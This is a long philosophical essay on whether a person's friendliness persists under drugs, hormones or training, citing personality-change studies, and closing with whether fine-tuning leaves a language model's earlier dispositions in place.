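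Witt's objection doesn't apply to Tess, because she was no longer on the drug when she made this judgment. It also can't be a general rule that people are most themselves without medication. One explanation is that Prozac gave her back the self she had before the abuse. Ahlin Marceta notes that this assumes something in her had stayed the same. Those who believe in a hidden friendliness make the same assumption about Anna.

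Other writers worry that such drugs take people away from themselves. DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, discusses the bioethicist Carl Elliott's fear that giving someone a different personality means, in some sense, "transforming him into a new person". DeGrazia thinks this fear confuses two senses of identity:

- Numerical identity is being one and the same individual over time.
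- Narrative identity is a person's conception of herself, including her central values, her life story and the roles she identifies with.

Someone who takes an antidepressant remains the same person. She remembers her life before the drug and keeps most of her intentions. Her conception of herself may change, but DeGrazia sees nothing wrong with that if she freely consents. In his example, Chris has had years of psychotherapy and wants a drug to make him more outgoing and less prone to second-guess himself and others. We generally applaud people who overcome excessive shyness by effort, and DeGrazia sees no reason why it would be wrong to change the same trait with a drug. Elliott later suggests, in *Enhancement Technologies and the Modern Self*, that the unease is often less about the technologies than about the desires they express. Anna's friends may be less bothered by the hormone than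 by her wish not to need people so much.

The dispute partly reflects two ideas of authenticity, which *‘Drugs That Make You Feel Bad’?* distinguishes as self-discovery and self-creation. On the first, authenticity means being true to a self that is already there, and Anna's old friendliness might be part of that self. On the second, it means consciously shaping what one is like, so Anna can authentically become curt. But then she is no longer friendly, since nobody can give up a trait and still have it. In defending drugs like Chris's, DeGrazia defends real change, so his argument does not support the view that Anna is the same underneath.

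### What people call the true self

Experiments on how people judge who someone really is suggest that we should be careful with intuitions about it. Anna's friends, for example, might insist that the real Anna is friendly, regardless of what philosophers conclude.

In Strohminger and Nichols's *The essential moral self* (2014), 209 Americans imagined pills that would each permanently remove one of 62 mental traits or abilities. They rated how much a person would change, from 0 per cent ("the same person as before") to 100 per cent. Removing a moral trait scored 60.7 on average and a personality trait 51.8. Desires, memories and perceptual abilities all scored around 40. Politeness, which independent coders had classed as moral, scored 56.4, and shyness, classed as personality, scored 57.3, so it may not matter much here which kind of trait friendliness is. In another experiment, 148 people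 read about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after an accident. They rated whether he was still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 if his mind was unchanged, 3.7 if he had lost his memories and 4.8 if he had lost his moral conscience. FORRT's entry on the paper, in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful repeat by Feldman and Wong in 2025.

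These results help explain why Anna's friends feel that they have lost *her*, and not just pleasant conversation. They can't show whether her friendliness has survived, because participants knew that the pill had removed the trait. They also don't show that people locate the self only in good traits, since removing "being a jerk" scored 64.0, almost the same as removing empathy, at 64.3.

People are less even-handed when they judge which version of someone is the true one. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers see a person's true self more in behaviour they consider morally good than in behaviour they consider bad, and that the observers' own values affect this judgement. In a well-known case from this research, a man is attracted to other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals tend to see his true self in the desire, while conservatives tend to see it in the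 belief.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two of Newman and colleagues' studies and also found that people tend to see changes for the better as reflecting the true self more than changes for the worse. The effect was smaller when participants had to choose between fixed answers. Its partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size, was 0.39 in the original and 0.20 in the replication, according to FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*. On a rating scale, changes for the better scored 68.4 as reflections of the true self and changes for the worse scored 54.9, according to Lee and Feldman's *Reply to decision letter #372*, written during peer review. The gap of 13.5 points is smaller than the standard deviation of either rating, so the tendency is clear on average but many individual answers would not fit it.

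Suppose that Boris has been curt for as long as anyone has known him, and that a course and a hormone make him warm. The arguments about inner blockers apply to him as they do to Anna. If her friendliness is still there behind the hormone, so is his curtness. Yet many people would probably say that he had been kind all along and the treatment had let his kindness out. This is a guess from the experiments' results, since none of them tested such a case. But anyone who finds it natural to say that Anna is *still* friendly and Boris was *always* kind should suspect that they are judging by which traits they approve of. Approval can also lead people to deny that Anna is still friendly. A friend who thought that people walked all over her may say that the course brought out the real Anna.

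It is unclear what participants mean by "true self". One contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* complains that the questions and answers in these studies need more context, and mentions that Strohminger herself calls the true self a folk concept. Someone who says that Anna is "really" warm may only mean that she is at her best when she is warm. A biased judgment can also still be correct. If the hormone merely blocks a signal, as in the case that best fits Tugby's removal test, there is an argument that Anna's friendliness survives, whether or not anybody likes that trait. But the experiments do weaken the intuition as evidence on its own.

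### Praise, blame and consent

We hold people responsible for their traits in a way that we don't for their phobias. Fileva notes that we tell people to stop being cowards, but not to stop disliking the smell of petrol. On her account, Anna can deserve blame for shutting the door, whichever half of the treatment made her want to. The hormone excuses her only to the extent that it has impaired her ability to reflect and restrain herself. Huck's case suggests that she also deserved credit for her old warmth, even if it took her no effort.

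In practice, people may use a different rule to decide what to excuse. The five experiments in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* indicate that believing the true self is good affects whether people think someone deserves praise or blame, and whether they see weakness of will. Anna's friends might therefore excuse her curt replies as not really hers and credit her with every kind one, without knowing what the hormone does.

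Consent is a harder problem, because DeGrazia's defence of such treatments depends on it. Kelly agreed to become more cheerful but hadn't agreed to become someone with different wishes. Varelius concedes that Kelly's original decision may not have been autonomous, since she didn't know her wishes could change, but thinks that her later approval doesn't have this defect. Anna's doctor would at least have to warn her that the hormone may change how she feels about other people, and perhaps whether she minds that change.

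Suppose Anna hears the warning and says she would want to stop if she turned cold. Six months later she has turned cold, has never been happier and wants to continue. If Witt is right, her new wish is a product of the treatment and can't serve as consent to more of it. Varelius's argument suggests that it can, provided she understands what has happened to her and nobody else is controlling her. In version 1, the doctor could propose a break and ask her again once the hormone had left her body. Tess was in roughly that position when she judged Prozac. In version 2, a break would change nothing, so the doctor could only ask Anna while she no longer minds being cold.

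## Whether it matters that the change wears off: drugs, hormones and training in people

In version 1 of Anna's story, the curtness ends when the treatment stops. According to Michael Fara, that is a reason to say she stayed friendly throughout. His example, as Handfield and Bird report it, is a person who gets a stomach ache from very acidic food such as lemons. If she drinks milk first, a lemon does her no harm for a while. Fara thinks she still has the disposition to get a stomach ache, but the milk masks it. If a surgeon instead operates on her gut so that she can digest acid better, she loses the disposition. The milk and the operation both work inside her body to prevent the pain, but the effect of the operation is relatively permanent.

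Handfield and Bird grant this only for the sake of argument. They think one could equally say that the milk, once digested, temporarily removes the disposition. But their argument depends only on the permanent cases, such as lifelong poor concentration. If Fara is right, Anna is still friendly in version 1 but not in version 2.

Fara's general theory of dispositions, set out in his dissertation *Dispositions and Their Ascriptions*, suggests why time might matter. On his account, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way exactly when it habitually does so in the relevant conditions, because of some property of its own. A sentence that describes a habit, such as "Anna chats to her neighbour when they meet", can be true despite exceptions. It stays true if Anna lost her voice for a week in March and only waved, but it is false if she has only nodded for ten years, whatever the reason.

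### A treatment taken for life

Suppose Anna and another woman, Beth, take the same hormone and are exactly alike today. Anna's doctor will stop her treatment in June, and Beth's will renew hers for life. If only duration matters, Anna is friendly today and Beth is not. And if Anna's doctor changes his mind in May and keeps her on the hormone for good, then she wasn't friendly in April either. That is hard to accept, because a doctor's later decision is not a fact about her character in April.

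"Permanent" could instead mean that a change would last without anyone keeping it up. Beth's curtness would then be temporary, even if it lasts until she dies, because it would end if she missed enough prescriptions. An example from Handfield and Bird fits this reading. They say that freezing a human body would act as an antidote to its disposition to decay without removing that disposition. A body could stay frozen for centuries, and its low temperature is a feature of the body itself, yet it still seems disposed to decay, perhaps because someone has to keep the freezer running.

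This is an improvement, but people's judgments don't follow it consistently. A man who has taken a tablet every morning for forty years, and has never lost his temper in that time, might say he has a bad temper and the tablets control it. His grandchildren, who have only known him calm, would probably be surprised.

Both readings also have a deeper problem. They describe the interference but leave out what happens to the trait in the meantime. A plaster cast stops a strong leg from kicking for eight weeks. The restriction is temporary and needs no explanation beyond the plaster. At first the cast only masks the leg's strength, but the muscles waste inside it, and by the time it comes off the strength is gone. A hormone that leaves Anna's blood within days might similarly have let whatever made her warm wither. Whether anything like this happens to traits is a question for experiments.

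### What antidepressants change

Most of the experiments measure five broad traits: neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low), extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Friendliness belongs mostly to agreeableness and extraversion.

In a trial reported in *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009), Tang and colleagues randomly assigned 240 adults with moderate to severe depression to the antidepressant paroxetine (120 patients), a placebo (60) or cognitive therapy (60). The placebo group became much less depressed, by 1.2 standard deviations on a standard scale, but their neuroticism fell by only 0.18 standard deviations and their extraversion rose by only 0.08, and neither personality change was statistically significant. Patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism, and 3.5 times as much in extraversion, as placebo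 patients whose depression had improved equally.

This comparison matters because depressed people tend to describe themselves in gloomy terms. A patient may tick "I often feel inferior to others" in January and not in March because her mood has lifted, though her character hasn't changed. If mood explained all of the change, placebo patients whose mood improved as much should have reported equally large changes in personality. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* also reports that paroxetine still reduced neuroticism more than a placebo did after the researchers controlled for three measures of psychological symptoms together.

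The American National Institute of Mental Health suggests that antidepressants of this kind may change personality and thereby lift depression, or may act on a third factor that underlies both, so the drug may not act on personality directly. The personality scores also all came from the patients' own answers, and a patient who says that she now enjoys company may not be any more pleasant to be with.

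The effect may also depend on a person's initial level of the trait. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* reports a trial of a similar drug, escitalopram, in healthy people with a depressed parent, sibling or child. The drug had no major direct effect on their neuroticism, but their scores were low to medium before treatment, so there may have been little for it to reduce.

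In another experiment with paroxetine, researchers observed conduct, which questionnaires leave out. They gave healthy volunteers either 20 milligrams of the drug or a placebo daily for four weeks, and 48 of the 51 finished. At the start, after one week and after four, each volunteer solved puzzles with a new partner from the other group while a hidden camera recorded them. Raters who didn't know who was on the drug counted how often each volunteer made a suggestion, gave an order or grabbed the pieces to solve the puzzle alone. Each volunteer's score was the number of suggestions minus the number of orders and grabs.

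After one week, the volunteers on paroxetine scored higher for cooperation than those on the placebo. By week four the difference between the groups had disappeared, although volunteers with more of the drug in their blood still tended to be more cooperative. The paroxetine group also reported less hostility and fewer negative feelings, but no increase in positive ones. These results fit better with the drug making people less irritable than with it making them fonder of others. If Anna's hormone had the opposite effect, it might make her neighbour irritate her without reducing her fondness for him, which would resemble version 3.

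Drugs can also affect reactions that seem closer to a person's values. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Crockett, Clark and colleagues gave healthy volunteers the antidepressant citalopram and compared its effects with those of another drug and a placebo. Citalopram made the volunteers more averse to personally harming others, which changed their moral judgments and their behavior in laboratory tests. If someone took such a drug and became gentler, it would be hard to say that only her mood had changed, although reluctance to harm people in an experiment is much less than a stable disposition to be kind.

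Most of these changes make people warmer, so the participants in the trials are more like Boris, the curt man whom a treatment makes warm, than like Anna.

### Testosterone and brain stimulation

Kordsmeyer and Penke (2019), in *Effects of male testosterone and its interaction with cortisol*, tried to raise the testosterone of 165 young men by having them compete in pairs in front of a female experimenter. Compared with a control group, the men who competed described themselves as more competitive, and observers who watched videos of them rated them as more self-assured. How far these ratings rose depended partly on how strongly a man's testosterone responded.

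The researchers didn't give anyone testosterone, so the contest may have affected the men's hormones and their manner separately. They also measured momentary states, which don't show that a man's character has changed. The results make it believable that a hormone could help make Anna firmer, but a self-assured person need not be cold, so they don't explain why she shuts the door on her neighbour.

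Deep brain stimulation, which delivers electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain, provides some evidence of larger changes. Doctors use it to relieve the stiffness and tremor of Parkinson's disease. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* reports on 40 patients assessed before surgery and after three months of stimulation. The patients rated themselves as less persistent after stimulation, and their relatives reported that the patients acted with less forethought. But doctors had also reduced the patients' Parkinson's drugs, which act on the brain's dopamine system, so the stimulation may not have been the only cause.

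Interviews better show what it is like to live with such changes. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a relative describes a man who now cries at films, which he had never done before, and a patient recalls being so irritable that he drove everyone in the hospital crazy. Only a few participants described personality changes. Some of these changes disappeared within a few months of the operation, while others remained. In some cases they exaggerated traits that had developed during the illness.

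The changes that disappeared do not by themselves show that stimulation had only masked the patient's character. A patient may recover his old temper because his brain has healed from the surgery or adapted to the pulses, or because a doctor has adjusted the settings. If he recovers while the stimulation continues, the recovery did not come from removing the supposed mask. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, also point to a lack of randomised trials, which makes it hard to separate the effects of stimulation from those of the disease.

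### Training

*A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017), by Brent Roberts and colleagues, combines 207 studies that tracked personality traits during an intervention, usually psychotherapy. Over an average of 24 weeks, traits changed by about 0.37 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a change of that size would move someone from the middle of the group past about 14 per cent of the others. Emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, changed most, followed by extraversion. The type of therapy made little difference.

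Anna's change is much larger than this. Suppose people's usual levels of friendliness, on a scale from 1 to 7, have a standard deviation of 1 point. If she drops from 5.5 to 2.5, she has changed by 3 standard deviations, about eight times the average change in the review. The results may therefore not apply to her, since a small shift in a trait may work differently from its apparent disappearance.

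Roberts says, however, that the changes lasted well over a year after therapy and showed no sign of fading. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, about 50 of the studies followed people well past the end of treatment. Roberts takes the persistence as one sign that therapy changed traits and not just moods. Another is that people who were not in distress to begin with, and so had no depression to recover from, also changed. He calls the conclusion tentative because few of the studies measured moods and traits side by side. The studies were also small, averaging 91 participants.

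One study tracked both traits and symptoms, including mood, in 79 young patients who went through a four-week programme for substance use. It tested them 15 times over 28 weeks. Their symptoms changed along with their traits, but did not fully account for the changes in traits. Most of the change in traits came during the programme and was still there at the last test.

Roberts found that most of the change occurs in the first month of therapy, which he considers the most surprising result of the review. A change this quick can still be a change of character, because speed is poor evidence that the old trait remains. If a woman stops being timid in four weeks and is still bold a year later, few people would insist that she is timid underneath.

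Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, asked friends and relatives as well as the participants. They recruited 1,523 people who wanted to change a trait and gave them three months of coaching by smartphone. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention* explains that twice a day a chatbot offered them encouragement, information and tasks to try. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* says that the coaching aimed to help people understand their own assumptions and motives, and to get them to practise behaviour outside their comfort zone. Anna's course could well have done both.

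The ratings changed as follows, in standard deviations:

| Who gave the ratings | Participants who wanted more of a trait | Participants who wanted less of a trait |
|---|---|---|
| The participants | +0.52 | −0.58 |
| Friends, relatives or partners | +0.35 | −0.22 (not statistically significant) |

Participants may have exaggerated their progress, since they had chosen their goals and worked on them for three months. But the type of goal could also explain why friends noticed less. The most common goal, chosen by 26.7 per cent of participants, was to have fewer negative emotions, and a friend may not see that someone worries less. In version 3 of Anna's story, by contrast, her friends would report a large drop in warmth, while her own ratings of how she feels about people would hardly change.

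The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended. By then there was no untreated group to compare with, because the control group had started the coaching after a one-month wait. So the trial is stronger evidence that coaching changes traits than that the changes last.

*Volitional personality trait change* describes the coaching that most resembles an assertiveness drill. It reports two randomised experiments, each lasting 16 weeks. One of the two methods tested had no effect. In the other, people learned to make plans like "if this happens, I will do that", which helped them change the traits they wanted to change. Anna's plan might have been "if my neighbour asks for a favour, I will say no". In both experiments, people's daily behaviour changed along with their descriptions of themselves.

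A narrow exercise can have wider effects, too. The W. W. Norton textbook chapter *Personality Change* describes a woman who overcame her fear of snakes at a clinic, enough to handle a boa constrictor, and then went home and confronted her landlord for the first time about her broken toilet. The psychologist who described her case preferred not to speak of traits, but *Personality Change* interprets her behavior as a sign that she had become more assertive. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests how a course on saying no might affect how Anna greets people.

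Older people also seem capable of such changes. Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, found similar effects in older and younger adults. Anna's age would therefore be a weak reason to doubt that the course could have changed her.

### After the treatment ends

Whether a change lasts doesn't depend simply on whether a drug or training caused it. The psychedelic drug psilocybin leaves the body within about a day. *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* reports that patients with depression that had resisted other treatments were less neurotic and more extraverted three months after taking it, though no more agreeable. They knew what they were taking, and there was no placebo group, so hope or recovery from depression may explain part of the change. In any case, the change continued after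 the drug had left the body, so something else was sustaining it. The effects of training can wear off. W. W. Norton's chapter mentions a large Finnish programme that tried to teach social skills to teenagers who had been arrested. It seemed to make another arrest less likely for about a year, and then the effect disappeared.

To find out what happens to a trait when people stop taking a drug, researchers have to measure them before and after they stop. The healthy volunteers who solved puzzles in pairs took their last test while still on paroxetine, so their results can't show this. *Delay discounting correlates with depression but does not predict relapse* describes a more suitable study, which compared two groups of patients who had recovered from depression on antidepressants. One group took a test, came off the drug and took the test again. The other took both tests before coming off.

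The test measured how strongly participants preferred a small reward soon to a larger one later, which psychologists treat as a form of impulsivity. Those who had stopped the drug changed no more than those who had continued, although the researchers had expected that stopping might make people more impulsive. A related study found that stopping also made no difference to how readily patients worked harder for a bigger reward.

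The drug may have changed the patients for good, or it may never have affected their impulsivity, in which case stopping it had nothing to undo. To tell which, the researchers would also have needed to test the patients before they first took an antidepressant. Anna's case needs the same comparison. Her friends know what she was like before the hormone and during it, so if she stops, they can compare all three periods. Patience with rewards is also a different trait from friendliness, so her warmth might return even if her impulsivity stayed the same.

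### When a trait comes back

Suppose Anna takes her last dose in June and is her old self by July. According to the recovery test, a trait was there all along if it returns once the interference ends, without the person having to relearn it. Anna seems to pass easily.

In a large German study described in W. W. Norton's chapter, people who lost their jobs became less agreeable, less conscientious and less open over four years. If they found work again, their traits soon returned to their earlier levels. Some of them may have become agreeable again through working, since a job gives people daily practice in getting on with others. So the recovery does not show that unemployment had only hidden their agreeableness.

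Parkinson's disease raises the same question over a longer period. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* describes interviews with patients and their relatives before brain stimulation and nine months afterwards. Doctors had diagnosed the disease 3 to 12 years earlier. In some cases, the treatment helped restore the person the patient had been before the illness. Because the disease is permanent, Fara's rule would lead us to expect that it had removed the old traits. If those traits survived the disease, the rule is wrong. But saying that the treatment restored the old self also fits the view that the old self had gone and then came back.

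The leg in plaster shows why the test is too generous. The leg is weak when the cast comes off, even though the muscles regrow over some weeks of ordinary walking and nobody has to learn how to kick again. Likewise, Anna's brain might repair itself after the hormone has gone, so that her warmth returns without any effort, even though for some months she had lost whatever produced it.

Timing would help to separate the two possibilities. Suppose the hormone clears from Anna's body in three days, and she was warm in 90 of every 100 encounters before the treatment and in 10 during it. If she is back at 90 on the fourth day, there has been little time for anything to regrow. If she is warm in 20 of every 100 encounters in the first week, 45 in the fifth and 85 in the twelfth, it is more likely that her brain was rebuilding something or that she was relearning it. Tess had been off Prozac for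 about eight months when she told her psychiatrist that she wasn't herself. Prozac leaves the body much sooner than that, so it had probably not just been suppressing her old difficulties while they remained unchanged.

Timing is better evidence if the change can be reversed and repeated several times. One example is the man whose sexual interest in children came and went with his brain tumour. A brain stimulator could provide a stricter test, because a doctor can switch it off and on again. If a patient became gentle within a minute of every switch-off, he could not plausibly be relearning gentleness each time. The test would have to be blind, since a patient who knows that the current is off may behave as he thinks he should.

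The details of what returns are also evidence. Suppose that before the treatment, Anna was especially kind to shy people and teased one colleague about his bicycle. If both habits return at once, the old pattern has probably survived in her. Memory alone could explain the teasing, so how she treats shy people she has never met is better evidence. If she instead becomes warm in a new way, for example by being equally pleasant to everyone, she may have acquired another kind of friendliness.

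If Anna's warmth returns within days, in every detail, Choi and Tugby can still partly disagree. Tugby can say that the hormone was masking her warmth. Choi can agree that the source of her warmth survived and still say that she wasn't friendly in the meantime, just as the enchanted glass wasn't fragile. But if she recovers slowly because her brain has to rebuild whatever made her warm, there was nothing for the hormone to mask, and both should say that she had stopped being a friendly person.

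Even if Anna's warmth doesn't return at all after she comes off the hormone, her friendliness may not be gone. Stopping the hormone doesn't undo the course, and the habits she learned there may be enough to keep her curt. Her surroundings have probably changed too. After six months of nods, the neighbour may have stopped saying good morning and her colleagues may no longer ask her to lunch, so she has fewer chances and less reason to be warm. Before concluding that the friendliness has gone, her friends could take her somewhere she knows nobody, where people greet her like any other stranger, and see what she does.

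## Whether fine-tuning leaves a language model's earlier dispositions in place

Researchers can compare a language model with a copy saved before fine-tuning, whereas nobody can keep a copy of Anna from before her treatment. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and fine-tuning is further training that changes them. Anyone who has saved the old weights can ask the old and new models the same question, and can even move internal states from one into the other.

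Suppose a company fine-tunes a reliably warm help-desk model on thousands of curt replies until it is curt with everyone. Is the old friendliness still there? Experiments can test some things about the model that we can only guess at in Anna's case, but it is less clear what it means to call a model friendly.

### What a model can be disposed to do

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes narrow and wide versions of the theory that mental states consist of dispositions. Narrow versions include only dispositions to behave in certain ways and to enter other mental states. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's narrow version, for example, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Wide versions add dispositions to have conscious experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel holds a wide version for belief, so he would count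 a system with the right behaviour and processing but no experiences as a borderline case of a believer.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss beliefs and desires rather than character traits. Their subject is language agents, which combine a language model with software for memory and planning. One such agent, in a simulated town, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the residents and asked what they would like to do there. They argue that agents like this have beliefs and desires on narrow accounts of those states.

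If the same approach works for traits, the help-desk model was friendly in the narrow sense as long as it was disposed to reply warmly and to process messages in ways that led to warm replies, such as detecting that a customer was upset. To be friendly in the wide sense, it also had to be disposed to feel something, perhaps gladness at being able to help. Nobody knows whether it ever felt anything, so in the wide sense there may have been no friendliness for the fine-tuning to remove.

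Version 3 of Anna's story, in which she still feels the old warmth, has a counterpart in language models even on a narrow account. The processing that used to lead to a warm reply might still occur inside the model, with a later step making the reply curt.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, sets a higher standard. She thinks a system has character only if it has something at stake in its own continued operation, carries its history forward, and has a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. In her view, current language models don't meet these conditions, even though some contain representations of emotions that affect what they do. If she is right, the help-desk model never had a character, but it may still have had a friendly disposition in the narrow sense, and the fine-tuning experiments are evidence about dispositions of that kind.

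### Weights and prompts

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, then usually fine-tune it by training it on examples of good replies or by rewarding replies that people prefer. Both steps change the weights. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the weights then stay fixed while people use the model.

A prompt is text that the model reads before it answers, such as "You are a brisk assistant who never makes small talk". It doesn't change any weights, so if someone deletes it and starts a new conversation, the model behaves as it did before. A prompt is therefore like the manager who punishes small talk, whereas fine-tuning is like a change in Anna herself. Choi's duplicate test supports the same distinction, because a copy of the prompted model without its prompt would be warm, but every copy of the fine-tuned model is curt.

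In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of a model's apparent character comes from its prompt. Language models compared one another's answers against a written list of values, and the judgments of highly rated models counted for more. The researchers prompted each of five models to adopt five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). The persona explained 79 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the underlying model 21 per cent. Chang and colleagues take the 21 per cent as a sign that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

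These shares depend on the choice of personas. Five personas that differed only slightly in politeness would presumably have explained much less than 79 per cent. The 21 per cent reflects every difference between the companies' models, including their initial training text, so it doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning. But the result shows that a few sentences can greatly change how a model comes across. If the help-desk model turned curt overnight, its owners should first check whether someone had edited the prompt.

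Chang and colleagues also compared how loving the answers were from three versions of Llama 3.1 8b, an open model from Meta. The ordinary version scored 1426, a version with a prompt describing a loving character scored 1579, and a version fine-tuned on the same description scored 1573. On their scale, the 147-point gap between the fine-tuned and ordinary versions means that the fine-tuned one's underlying score was about 2.3 times as high. The 6-point gap between the prompted and fine-tuned versions is a difference of less than 4 per cent. Both loving versions also served as judges, which may have raised their scores. Even so, this test of conduct showed little difference between a trait trained into the weights and one produced by a prompt.

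### Subtracting the change

Tugby's removal test seems easy to apply to a fine-tuned model. Suppose that a single weight determines how strongly a greeting leads to a warm reply, and that the reply is warm if the greeting's strength multiplied by the weight is above 0.6. The weight is 0.8 at first, so a greeting of strength 1 gives 0.8 and the model replies warmly. Fine-tuning then changes the weight by −0.3:

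*new weight = old weight + change = 0.8 + (−0.3) = 0.5*

The same greeting now gives 0.5, and the reply is curt. Subtracting the change gives 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8, and the model is warm again. The same subtraction works for billions of weights at once and restores the old model exactly, apart from rounding errors.

However, engineers can store the change in two ways. They can keep it in an adapter, a separate set of numbers attached to the old weights, so that the model calculates 0.8 × 1 + (−0.3) × 1 = 0.5. Or they can add the change to the old weight and store only the result, so that the model calculates 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The two versions give the same output for every input. Should we say that the friendliness survives in one and not in the other?

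Tugby, Choi, Handfield and Bird did not write about adapters, so any answer extends their arguments. The version with the adapter fits the removal test very well because it contains a complete set of weights that is warm when run without the adapter, and detaching the adapter adds nothing. This version is like Batfink, the robot with the detachable safety device.

The merged model stores the weight as 0.5, with no record of the original 0.8 or the change of −0.3. The same 0.5 could have come from a model that was never warm, in which the weight started at 0.1 and rose by 0.4. To restore the old model, someone has to know the change, which is kept in a separate file. If the company loses that file, it can no longer subtract the change, even though the merged model is the same as before. Whether the change can be subtracted therefore depends on the company's records rather than on the model's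 dispositions.

It's also unclear how Tugby's ban on positive changes applies to a weight. Raising a weight from 0.5 to 0.8 or lowering it to 0.2 just replaces one number with another, without adding or removing a part.

It would be strange if the verdict on the whole model depended on how engineers stored the change. If merging destroyed the friendliness, the model lost a trait without a single reply changing. Anyone who thinks the friendliness is still there after merging must explain why a model whose weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5 doesn't have it too. Tugby could correctly answer that two things can behave alike and still differ inside, and the version with the separate adapter does have a friendly part. But as with the uranium and its safety equipment, the answer depends on which object the question is about. Customers deal with the old weights and the adapter together, and that combination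 is curt whether or not they are merged.

### Is fine-tuning superficial?

Fine-tuning may leave most of a model as it was, even if nobody can subtract what it changed. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) summarises it as the claim that fine-tuning mostly teaches format and style. On this view, a model's abilities come from its original training. About 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to turn a raw model into a capable assistant. A 2024 study found that the raw model would have predicted the same token at most points in a fine-tuned model's answer, and that the differences were mostly stylistic.

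Lin objects to the related idea that fine-tuning adds a removable filter to a neutral core. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it produces a different policy, meaning a different rule for how likely each next token is, given the text so far. He warns that people who imagine a filter tend to assume that the training is reversible and has no drawbacks. He suggests measuring its effects by comparing the model with and without fine-tuning while leaving any external filters unchanged.

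Lin and the defenders of the hypothesis could both be largely right, since a model can retain all its earlier knowledge and still answer differently. But the hypothesis gives little support to the claim that the help-desk model is still friendly, because much of a help-desk model's friendliness is style. Even if training has only stopped it from asking how a customer is getting on or apologizing for the delay, it has removed most of what made the model friendly in the narrow sense.

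Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined where in a language model the changes from fine-tuning occur. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. The researchers compared raw and fine-tuned versions of open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, using a similarity score that is 1 when two models represent the relations among a set of inputs in the same way. In the largest model, the score stayed above 0.98 for roughly the first 56 layers and then fell to about 0.94 in the last one.

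A score as high as 0.94 doesn't mean that 94 per cent of a trait is left. The answer takes shape in the last layers, so a modest change near the output could make every reply curt. When the researchers tried to read the next token directly from an intermediate layer of the largest model, they were right less than 5 per cent of the time for the first 50 layers. On a test of general knowledge, their accuracy rose to over 60 per cent within the last 14.

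The weights in lower layers also changed. In a separate training run on a model with 13 billion weights, the last layer changed only about twice as much as the early ones. Some learning also seems to need changes below the top layers. When Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics, it got 13.5 per cent of the problems right if they adjusted only the top fifth of its layers, and 19 per cent if they adjusted all of them. A larger model got 37.5 per cent right when they adjusted only a single fifth of its layers, away from both ends, and 28 per cent when they adjusted all of them. They didn't train any model to be warm or curt, so it remains unclear how deep a change of manner goes.

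### How much of an answer comes from fine-tuning

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measured how much fine-tuning contributes to a single answer. At each layer, they run both the old layer and the new one on the fine-tuned model's internal state. The old layer's output is the pre-training component, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning component. They add up each component over all the layers, looking only at the last token of the prompt, and define the Tuning Contribution, or TuCo, as

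*TuCo = F / (P + F)*

where P is the size of the pre-training total and F is the size of the fine-tuning total. If P is 90 and F is 10, TuCo is 0.1.

They also multiplied the fine-tuning component by factors between 0.75 and 1.25, which is a little like changing the dose of Anna's hormone. In Llama 2 13B, a 25 per cent increase in the component raised agreement with statements of Christian belief by 24 per cent. They then tested nine models on 23 sets of yes-or-no questions, many of them about personality and political views. With the factor that most reduced agreement in each set, agreement fell by an average of 2.8 to 25.2 per cent, depending on the model. The size of the fine-tuning component therefore affects how a model describes its own views, although such answers are no better as evidence of conduct than a person's answers to a questionnaire.

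Fine-tuning tends to contribute more to a model's handling of chats than of ordinary web text. In eight of the nine models, a randomly chosen chat has a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen passage of web text at least 89 per cent of the time. In the ninth, the figure is 63 per cent. The help-desk model might therefore be curt in chats but continue a short story about a kind neighbour much as it did before fine-tuning, just as Anna might be curt only at work.

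Nuti and colleagues prove that the final internal states of the two models can't be far apart if the fine-tuning component stays small enough:

*distance ≤ L × M × (1 + K)^L × β / (1 − β)*

Here L is the number of layers, M is the largest output an old layer can give, K is how sensitive an old layer is to changes in its input, and β is the largest share that the fine-tuning component reaches at any layer. The guarantee is weak for a deep model. With 40 layers and a K of 1, the factor (1 + K)^L is 2^40, or about a trillion, so β would have to be tiny for the formula to rule out a large difference.

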